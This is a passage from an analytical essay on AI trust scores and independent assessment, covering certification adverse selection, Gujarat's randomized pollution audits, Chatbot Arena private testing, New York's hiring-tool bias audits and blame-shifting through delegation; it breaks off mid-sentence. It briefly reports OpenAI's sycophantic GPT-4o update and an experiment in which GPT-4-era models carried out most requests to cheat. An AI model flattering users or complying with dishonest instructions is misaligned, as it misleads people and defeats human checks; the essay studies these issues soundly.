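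Certificates can also mislead because of who applies for them. Websites paid TRUSTe for a seal meant to reassure visitors about privacy. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, Benjamin Edelman (2011) found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. A well-known shop gains little from a seal, while a dubious one may need it to attract customers, and TRUSTe did little to keep dubious sites out. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and seemed to indicate a safer site.

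This can happen even when assessments are honest. Suppose that 30% of the companies that apply for a certificate are unsafe, compared with 10% of those that don't. If the assessor rejects half of the unsafe applicants and none of the safe ones, then out of every 100 applicants, 15 unsafe and 70 safe companies get the certificate. About 18% of certified companies are therefore unsafe, which is lower than the 30% among all applicants but higher than the 10% among companies that never applied. A buyer who knows only that a vendor has a certificate could be choosing from the riskier group.

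### Random assignment of auditors in Gujarat

The strongest causal evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Under the original rules, the plant hired and paid the auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

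These safeguards did not work. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

The researchers and the state regulator then ran an experiment with all 473 eligible plants in the regions around two cities. For two years, a random half of the plants followed new rules:

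- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

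Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of their particle readings just below the limit, where only 19% of back-check readings fell. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the limit. The new rules reduced the share of these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

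Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations at plants under the new rules. This is good evidence that the incentives changed the auditors' behaviour, because replacing dishonest firms with honest ones cannot explain the result.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and limiting the influence of extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so an honest report put the dirtiest plants at the greatest risk. An honest trust score would likewise do little to change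 a vendor's behaviour if a bad score had no consequences.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had its own effect. The researchers also argue that higher pay alone would have achieved little, because auditors could have kept the money or passed it back to their clients.

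Gujarat adopted much of the system statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed price. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that academic auditors recheck the work. The plant still pays, but it can no longer choose the auditor or negotiate the price. AI vendors could keep paying for assessments under a similar rule, but the experiment did not test this version because its auditors were paid from a central fund.

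Back-checks would be less conclusive for AI than for pollution, where two technicians can measure the same smoke with the same equipment. A second assessor who repeats an AI test can discover that the first invented or altered results, but if the test measures the wrong thing, both will honestly report the same misleading score.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

AI developers have been able to choose which of their scores to publish on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these comparisons and found that developers could privately test several unreleased versions of a model without having to publish every score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

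Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say the study grew out of their experience submitting models.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the resulting bias is small. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On LMArena's Elo scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of comparisons against an equally good model. LMArena objects to a simulation by Singh's team that showed gains of more than 100 points, enough to win about 64% of comparisons. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution and that the chosen variance determined the result. The example with three assessors likewise explains how the bias arises but not how large it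 is, which only repeated tests of a real system can show.

LMArena also points out that users keep voting after a model's release. A version that was lucky in private testing is no more likely than any other to be lucky with new voters, so the bias fades. This is a good defence of a leaderboard that constantly collects votes, but not of a certificate or a fixed benchmark, where a lucky result stands until someone repeats the test.

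New votes also cannot remove an advantage from suiting the voters' taste. By testing 27 versions, a developer can find the one whose style people like best. LMArena considers this a benefit because it believes a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the buyer wants a model people enjoy using, but it could be harmful for a buyer concerned about safety, since OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o also did well with users at first.

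Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on a leaderboard after customising it to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces a statement by the leaderboard's operators that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. They also added the publicly released version to the leaderboard. Any trust score has the same weakness if it does not identify the exact version the assessor tested.

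The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says it published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer can submit as many versions as capacity allows. It also says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, though Singh and colleagues explain that Cohere began private testing as part of their study.

Developers with more models on the leaderboard also learn more about what voters ask. Singh's team estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In an experiment, increasing the share of this data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that the test uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on the leaderboard.

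Singh and colleagues want the operators to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions each developer can test at once, for example to three. LMArena instead promised that if a developer has tested more than ten versions in parallel, it will label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive. The new votes reduce the effect of luck on the score, but outsiders still cannot see how many versions did badly. Willison argues that the operators' first replies also did not address the main issue, which is developers' incentive to submit dozens of versions and hide all but the best.

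### Disclosure and levels of assurance

Requiring assessors to publish every result would probably reduce shopping for AI trust scores, but developers could get around the rule where they can run the test themselves. Many benchmarks are public, so a developer can privately test dozens of versions of its model and submit only the one that scores best. The rule would work better if the assessor kept the test items secret and ran every test itself.

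RiskRubric addresses a narrower conflict of interest by requiring assessors to disclose when they score their own products. According to Catteddu, the rule also covers affiliates' products, and assessors must keep the raw test results for audit. The disclosure warns buyers about a possible bias but does not tell them how much to discount the score. The Cloud Security Alliance could estimate the discount by comparing an engine's scores for its owner's products with other engines' scores for them. Catteddu's description of the rule does not mention the engine owner's customers, who may matter just as much to the owner's income. Stored results will deter cheating only if someone regularly examines them.

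Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor has verified independently. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2, auditors use more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Auditors cannot yet carry out audits at AAL-3 or AAL-4. At AAL-4, they could rule out any serious deception by the company.

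A grade would be more useful with an assurance level, because a "B" from an auditor who has interviewed staff and inspected internal records is better evidence than a "B" from one who has read only the company's documents. But the levels are new, and it would take years to learn whether systems audited at a higher level cause fewer incidents.

Auditors can also depend on a developer without taking its money. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors need the developer's cooperation to examine its next model, so they may avoid findings that could lead it to deny them access. Anthropic had similar power over METR's review of its risk report, because it could have vetoed publication.

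To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Gujarat's regulator had a similar power, but it made little difference until someone started checking the auditors' readings.

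Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and would gain business from it. The lead author, Miles Brundage, founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing but does not plan to conduct audits. AVERI's funders include the insurer AIUC, according to Kahn (2026) in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

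### Who else could pay

A third party, rather than the vendor, could pay the assessor. In a model by Wang and Xu (2015), this makes all credit rating agencies report truthfully. For AI, Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and an industry-wide levy as possible sources of funding. They do not recommend one yet, because there is little evidence on how well these options work.

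Paying assessors from a regulator's fund and assigning them at random is the option with the best evidence, because it is closest to the Gujarat experiment. It would be harder to do for AI. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of the most advanced models, and many of their organisations specialise in one risk, such as biological weapons or model deception. A regulator could not send a biology specialist to test a system's resistance to hackers, so it would have to assign assessors at random within each speciality. Some specialities may have too few assessors for random assignment to make a difference.

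An insurer has a strong reason to want an accurate assessment, but it pays only for losses the policy covers. If a policy is limited to $10 million, a failure that does $1 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $10 million. Disasters may also be so rare that a lenient assessor seems accurate for years. An insurer that both certifies vendors and sells them cover, as AIUC does, has a further conflict, because rejecting a vendor could mean losing a premium.

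Buyers suffer when a system fails, and Skreta and Veldkamp expect ratings that buyers request to be less biased. But it is hard to get buyers to pay for them. Suppose an assessment costs $100,000 and would be worth $20,000 to each of 50 buyers. It would be worth $1 million to them in total, but no single buyer would order it, and each would prefer to let others pay and then read the result. Credit rating agencies faced this problem when they charged investors. They switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, and Skreta and Veldkamp repeat a common explanation that photocopiers had made ratings easy to share.

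Buyers do not always want an accurate score either. Banks and insurers have benefited from generous credit ratings that reduced the capital they had to hold. A company whose own policy requires a minimum trust score could prefer a lenient assessor, especially if its managers have already chosen the system.

The main argument for having the vendor pay is that buyers would free-ride on assessments other buyers had paid for. A vendor can recover the cost from all the sales that a good score brings. The vendor also controls the system and its records, so an assessor needs its cooperation whoever pays. Skreta and Veldkamp accept that biased ratings may be better than none. An assessor's reputation also provides some protection against bias. Even in Gujarat's badly corrupted market, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

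Independent assessment also costs more. In Gujarat the new audit fee was almost twice what plants had been paying, and the back-checks cost extra. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the total cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. An AI vendor with few customers might be unable to afford a thorough assessment, and a high compulsory fee could keep it out of the market.

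These costs make it unrealistic to ban client payment for every AI trust score. For most systems it would be cheaper to let vendors pay but stop them from choosing the assessor, negotiating the fee or hiding the result. Funding from outside the industry would be easiest to justify for the most dangerous systems, where much of the harm could fall on people who are neither vendors nor buyers.

### Checking the assessor's work

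Assessors have more reason to be careful if someone checks a random sample of their work, whoever pays them. With back-checks on 20% of reports, an assessor who files ten false ones has an 89% chance that the checkers will examine at least one:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If a back-check costs as much as the original assessment, back-checking adds 20% to the total cost. The scheme also needs a penalty for assessors whose results fail the back-check, such as the lower pay in Gujarat.

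Comparing scores with later incidents would be a better test, because it could show whether the scores predict harm. The assessor would have to state in advance what each grade means, for example that a system with an A has at most a 1% chance of a serious incident within a year. If 200 systems received an A, the assessor should expect no more than about two incidents that year. Seven or more would happen less than 1% of the time if the stated risk were correct, so they would be strong evidence that the grade was too generous.

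A single company approves too few systems to run this comparison, but an assessor can combine the records of all the systems it has rated. It would need reliable incident reports, and vendors have reasons not to disclose incidents. Insurers are in a good position to start, because a policyholder must report an incident to make a claim. Their records would still leave out harm to people who never complain or sue.

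## Audits and numbers as sources of legitimacy

Even an honest, independent assessor helps little if the people who ask for a score do not want to know about the risk. Several historians and sociologists argue that organisations often want numbers and audits to make their decisions look proper to regulators, courts and customers. If they are right, a trust score could spread through an industry and satisfy everyone who asks for one without anyone learning which systems are dangerous.

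### Why officials turn to numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials adopt strict quantitative rules when outsiders distrust them and they are too weak to insist on their own judgement. A decision that follows from a formula looks impersonal, so it is harder to accuse the official of favouritism. Porter's explanation differs from the natural assumption that governments began to quantify their decisions because numbers had worked well in science.

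One of the main cases in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs. Electricity companies objected to public dams, railways objected to canals, and both sent people to Congress to attack the Corps's figures. The Corps also fought a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, over who should build a large dam on the Kings River in California. The two agencies counted benefits differently and got contradictory results. After more than a decade of open fighting, uniform methods seemed the only way to avoid a repeat, and the government increasingly recruited academic economists to apply them.

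This history is good evidence about why particular officials turned to numbers, but a few chosen cases can't show how common the motive is. Porter's theory would be doubtful if secure, trusted experts adopted rigid rules as readily as distrusted ones did. His comparison with French state engineers supports the theory, since they also calculated costs and benefits but had the standing to keep more discretion. For AI, the theory predicts that a procurement team whose decisions are often challenged will rely on a published score more than a respected research group will, but nobody seems to have tested this.

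Porter's history does not show that trusting experts works better, either. In his review of the book, *In Numbers We Trust* (Issues in Science and Technology), Jerome Ravetz recalls that Victorian actuaries persuaded the British government to regulate insurers through private understandings instead of standard accounts. Ravetz thinks this informal style persisted, and he partly blames it for the "mad cow" epidemic, when the government did not even create a database of affected cattle.

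### Audits that check the controls

In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power (1999) argues that political demands for accountability spread audits far beyond company accounts, and that people came to expect more of them than they could deliver. Auditors cannot watch everything a hospital does, so they check its system of control, meaning its procedures and the records its staff keep. The hospital then has a reason to produce whatever is easiest to audit.

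An AI company might require staff to test every agent before release. An auditor who finds a signed test report for each release would pass the company, even if the tests were too easy to reveal a dangerous fault.

Power's evidence comes mostly from British institutions. One example is value-for-money auditing, which was meant to examine whether public policies achieved their aims. According to a case study submitted to REF, Britain's assessment of university research, Power's work showed that these audits tended to focus on measurable outputs and cost instead. REF is close to the kind of exercise Power criticises, and the case study was written to promote the research.

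Writing in The Independent, Power accepted that rigorous audits are necessary because fraud and waste grow without them. He objected that Britain had let a narrow kind of audit displace accountability that was more public, local and face-to-face. The Gujarat experiment found that audits reduced harm, which counts against a more sweeping argument than his, although its auditors measured the smoke itself and not the plants' procedures.

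### Rules on paper and conduct in practice

Power's hospital could still have good procedures that its staff follow. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a more extreme possibility in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt offices, plans and procedures because society regards these as signs of a proper organisation, whether or not they help with the work. When the procedures get in the way, the organisation keeps them for show and lets staff carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan called this gap between procedures and practice decoupling. It lasts because everyone avoids looking too closely and assumes that colleagues are acting in good faith.

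Meyer and Rowan's paper mainly presents a theory, supported by examples and other people's research. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker tested part of it in 1983, using the spread of civil service reform among American cities from 1880 to 1935. A city's characteristics helped predict whether it adopted the reform early, which suggests that the first adopters had a problem to solve. Those characteristics did not predict later adoption, as one would expect if cities had begun to copy what a modern city was supposed to have. But a city that copies a reform to gain legitimacy may still benefit from it, so the motive doesn't prove decoupling. To show decoupling, researchers must compare the procedure with what people do. Power's later article, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, adds that such theories are better at explaining why organisations adopt doubtful practices than why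 those practices keep growing under criticism.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman applied similar ideas to law. American civil rights law prohibited employers from discriminating, but it was vague about what compliance required, focused on procedure and was weakly enforced. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she used a survey of 346 organisations to study when they created anti-discrimination rules and offices. She argued that these structures allowed symbolic compliance, in which employers displayed attention to the law while managers kept most of their freedom. But she thought the structures could become more than symbolic, because the people who staff them may come to fight for the law's aims.

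Compliance structures differ greatly in their effects. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces over three decades in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). Diversity training and diversity evaluations for managers did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Giving specific staff or a committee responsibility for the result worked best. So some compliance offices are more than symbolic, and a company that buys a trust score might gain more from also making someone responsible for what happens after deployment.

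### Rankings that change what they rank

Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) describes how law schools changed themselves to suit the formula behind the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings, a response quite different from decoupling. Schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores and into brochures for the academics who would rate the schools. Some placed students with low scores in part-time programmes that the formula did not count, or gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs.

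The rankings were also partly self-fulfilling. A large part of a school's rank came from reputation surveys, and professors who knew little about a school could rate it based on its previous rank. Applicants with high scores preferred highly ranked schools, and their scores then raised those schools' ranks further.

Sauder and Espeland argued in 2009 that law schools could not decouple because the rankings were public, came out every year and affected applicants, donors and staff. A trust score that decides large contracts could put the same pressure on developers. They would then work on whatever the assessor tests, which is good if the tests match the danger and wasteful if they don't. With either decoupling or reactivity, a score can improve without the system becoming safer. A researcher would look for unchanged conduct in the first case and for improvement only on the scored items in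 the second.

This research rests on interviews, more than 200 of them by the time of the book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). Deans may blame a ranking for choices they would have made anyway, and competition for students would have raised scholarship spending somewhat even without a ranking. Evidence that unranked schools had changed just as much, or that the changes had improved legal education, would weaken the argument.

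### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 offers a test of these ideas on AI. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check each tool every year for differences by sex and race. They must also publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

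If a tool selects 50 out of 100 men and 40 out of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the law requires no specific action based on the audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

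Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits by 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The study found 18 reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had posted a report.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

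Employers also had a reason to keep bad results private. A ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue them, while the fine for a violation was $500 to $1,500 a day. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools, perhaps most, would score below that level. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These are impressions, but they are consistent with employers publishing mainly good results.

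Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in all, and 53% of these had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is less of a contradiction than it seems. The 13 different reports in the earlier study averaged about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of all ratios are low and they are scattered at random, the share of such reports with at least one low ratio is:

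1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 50%

A more serious problem is missing data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would be 1.08. If it rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45 / 120 and the ratio 0.75. Applying this second, extreme assumption to each group in turn, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others.

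Some audits used test data instead of data from real applicants, and the city had set no requirements for test data. At least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the resulting ratios were unrelated to the tool.

The required measure can also fail to reveal a disparity in who gets interviewed. For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do so, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 14 men and six women, the selection rates are 14% for men and 6% for women, a ratio of about 0.43.

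The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints and received very few. However, the city's hotline had misdirected 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools, so the lack of complaints was not evidence that employers were obeying the law.

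The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a new commissioner, more staff and a strong interest in algorithmic decisions, so enforcement may become stricter. Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that Connecticut's law, which draws on New York's and takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no bias audit.

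### The charge of audit washing

Critics use the term "audit washing" for an audit that gives false assurance about an inadequate system. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of software that interprets DNA evidence, argues that the design of an auditing standard can contribute to audit washing, because an audit may satisfy the standard without achieving what the standard's creators wanted. Audit washing is close to risk laundering, but the fault lies in the audit, whereas a company can launder risk with a sound score by ignoring what it reveals.

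To support the charge against Local Law 144, a critic must show that the audits were weak and that they reassured someone. The weakness is well documented. As for reassurance, Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, and an auditor that declared tools to have "passed" although most applicants' demographic data were missing. They found no "failed" result from that auditor. Early news stories also said that the law made companies prove their software was not racist or sexist. But nobody has measured whether employers, judges or applicants believed such claims. Applicants probably took little reassurance from the audit reports, since even trained students struggled to find them.

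The low number of audits is also hard to reconcile with the theory that organisations adopt procedures to look legitimate. If a published audit reliably made an employer look responsible, more employers should have wanted one. Many seem to have decided that publishing a number was riskier than publishing none. Edelman's account fits better than Meyer and Rowan's because vague duties and weak enforcement are central to it, but the employers she describes at least created something they could show.

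Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) make a similar charge about benchmarks in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, writing that where safety is at stake, scores can become "de facto deployment justifications" while missing the most important failures. The research they cite on flaws in benchmarks supports the claim about missed failures. They offer no data on how companies decide to deploy, and they describe their article as a perspective piece, not an estimate of how common the problem is. The interviews with practitioners are mixed on the point, though one benchmark developer worried that a good score mainly lets a company say its product is fine.

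Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that an organisation can get better evidence by planting known errors among the cases its reviewers see and counting how many they catch. For trust scores, a company could send its approval committee an invented system with an A grade and a serious fault described in the supporting documents. If the committee approves it, the members are probably reading only the grade.

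### A published number gives critics something to dispute

Porter's history of the Corps of Engineers also contains a strong argument for publishing scores. Once the Corps had to justify projects with numbers, its opponents could question how it had sampled shippers, what interest rate it had assumed and how it had predicted freight traffic. An engineer's opinion that a canal was worthwhile would have given them much less to challenge. The opponents rarely won, but Porter writes that their challenges forced the Corps to spell out its methods and made its discretion hard to defend.

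The same is true of Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the random test data because the auditor had published a report, and the Comptroller could recheck the department's 32 reviews because the audits were public. The law may also have changed some conduct. *Null Compliance* reports that one employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. That may or may not have made its hiring fairer, since human recruiters are biased too and no law requires audits of them.

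Audits of AI have also had more direct consequences. Drawing on a review of audits done outside universities, *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites a British regulator that fined TikTok for misusing children's data. Unlike most buyers of a trust score, a regulator can demand records and punish the violations it finds.

Disputing a number takes skill and money, which weakens this defence. Railways and electricity companies had both, but a rejected job applicant lacks them and, in New York, could not sue under Local Law 144. Publishing a score therefore helps most when a rival, a journalist or a public body has a reason to check it and the underlying data are also public.

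### Restaurant hygiene grades

Restaurant hygiene grades are the standard example of a simple public score that improved conduct. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a grade card to display in the window. An inspection score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose and restaurants' revenue began to depend on their hygiene.

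Scores could rise without kitchens getting cleaner, since an inspector might round an 89 up to a 90 to spare a restaurant a B. Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital records. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and found that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%. For years this was among the best evidence that a letter grade can protect the public.

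In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found that the 20% reduction did not hold up with more hospital data and new records of reported illnesses. They pointed to the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which had struck Southern California before the grades began. If an outbreak raises admissions in a hypothetical county from the usual 1,000 a year to 1,250, and they then return to 1,000, they fall by 20% even if nothing else has changed. The rest of the state, with no outbreak, shows no such fall, so the comparison makes whatever the county did that year look effective. Ho and his co-authors found the same apparent benefit in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading.

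The reanalysis leaves it uncertain whether the grades reduced illness, but it doesn't overturn the finding that customers paid attention to them. A grade that customers follow and restaurants work to earn, without clear evidence that fewer people fall ill, is close to what the critics of audits and rankings describe.

Grades elsewhere had more obvious faults. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. In New York City, a good score was a poor predictor of cleanliness at a later inspection, and disputes over grades drew inspectors away from more serious hazards. The right to contest a score can therefore reduce safety if the same staff must handle disputes and look for hazards. Melissa Firestone and Craig Hedberg reported a more favourable result in 2018, finding that salmonella infections fell faster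 in New York City than in the rest of the state after grading began. Their comparison, like the one in Los Angeles, holds only if nothing else changed in the city at the same time.

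## How scores move blame and legal responsibility

A company that cites a trust score when it deploys an AI system may cite it again if the system causes harm. Its managers can blame the assessor, who can reply that a score is only an opinion. In experiments, people who delegate a decision receive less blame for it. Courts have been less predictable, and how well a score protects someone legally depends on whether they issued the score, sold the system or used the system.

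### Delegation and punishment

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) had groups of four students in Zurich divide 20 points. Player A could give everyone 5 points, or keep 9, give player B 9 and give the other two 1 each. A could also leave the choice to B. One of the two players who stood to lose could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the other players.

When A made the unfair choice directly, A lost an average of 4.27 points. When A delegated and B made the same choice, A lost only 1.31 and B lost 3.96. Delegation removed about 70% of A's punishment, although A could have guaranteed a fair division. Players seem to have expected this, because 56% delegated when others could punish and only 17% did when nobody could. Each version had about 35 players, but the difference is too large to plausibly be chance. In a version repeated over ten rounds, punishers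 did not become harsher towards players who delegated.

In another version, A could delegate to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair division. When it did, A lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing that division directly. So delegating even to a die, which has no expertise or intentions, reduced the punishment by about a third. A trust score probably falls between B and the die, because a formula produces it but people at a named organisation designed the formula.

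Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a measure of responsibility:

share of responsibility = increase in P(bad outcome) caused by one person / total increase caused by everyone

Suppose people expect a 30% chance that a company will approve a harmful system. A manager hands the decision to a committee that would approve it 40% of the time, and the committee approves it. The manager raised the probability from 30% to 40%, and the committee raised it from 40% to 100%, so the manager's share of the responsibility is 10 / 70, or about 14%. This measure predicted how participants assigned punishment better than measures based on outcomes or intentions did. Under this measure, someone who lets a die roll decide is fully responsible, but participants were more forgiving.

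Delegation can also make the decision itself more selfish. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) let people either share money with a recipient or hire an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could gain by lying. Some reported their own rolls, while others delegated the reporting to a machine. About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest, compared with 75% of those who gave the machine explicit rules, 50% of those who chose example data to train it, and 15% of those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize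 profit".

The 15% figure probably overstates the dishonesty, because anyone who chose one of the dial's five middle settings counted as a partial cheat, and some of them may not have clearly understood what the machine would do. The main findings still held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead. A manager who tells staff to "get this system above 75" gives a similarly vague instruction, and never has to ask anyone to hide a fault.

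When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. But the machines carried out the large majority of requests for full cheating, while about half of the human agents refused, even though complying would have earned them more. The machines were GPT-4 and other models of its generation, so current models may behave differently. A company that replaces a human reviewer with an automatic gate likewise loses the chance that the reviewer will refuse to approve a system that looks wrong.

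### When following an AI protects the person who used it

The best experiments on blame for using AI come from medicine. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment with 2,000 American adults as stand-ins for jurors. Each read about a cancer patient who was harmed after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a dose five times as high, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

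*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely on medical experts they appoint instead of juries. Higher ratings in the table suggest a lower risk of liability.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
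|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| High dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Doctors who rejected advice to give the standard dose got the lowest rating in every group, but they had departed from normal practice as well as from the AI's advice. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose is a fairer test of the AI's effect. In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not, a difference of 1.22. The difference was also 1.22 for the high dose. By 2023, both differences had shrunk to 0.42 in the American sample.

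Agreement with the AI therefore still helped, but only about a third as much. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, but the second experiment also worded its question differently. Among the German public, the differences were 0.30 for the standard dose and 0.07 for the high one.

Radiologists seem more likely to be held liable for missing an abnormality if an AI found it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people judged lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In a case about a brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

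These incentives can make following a score the safe choice for the decision-maker even when it is the more dangerous one for everybody else. The decision-maker's risk of blame is:

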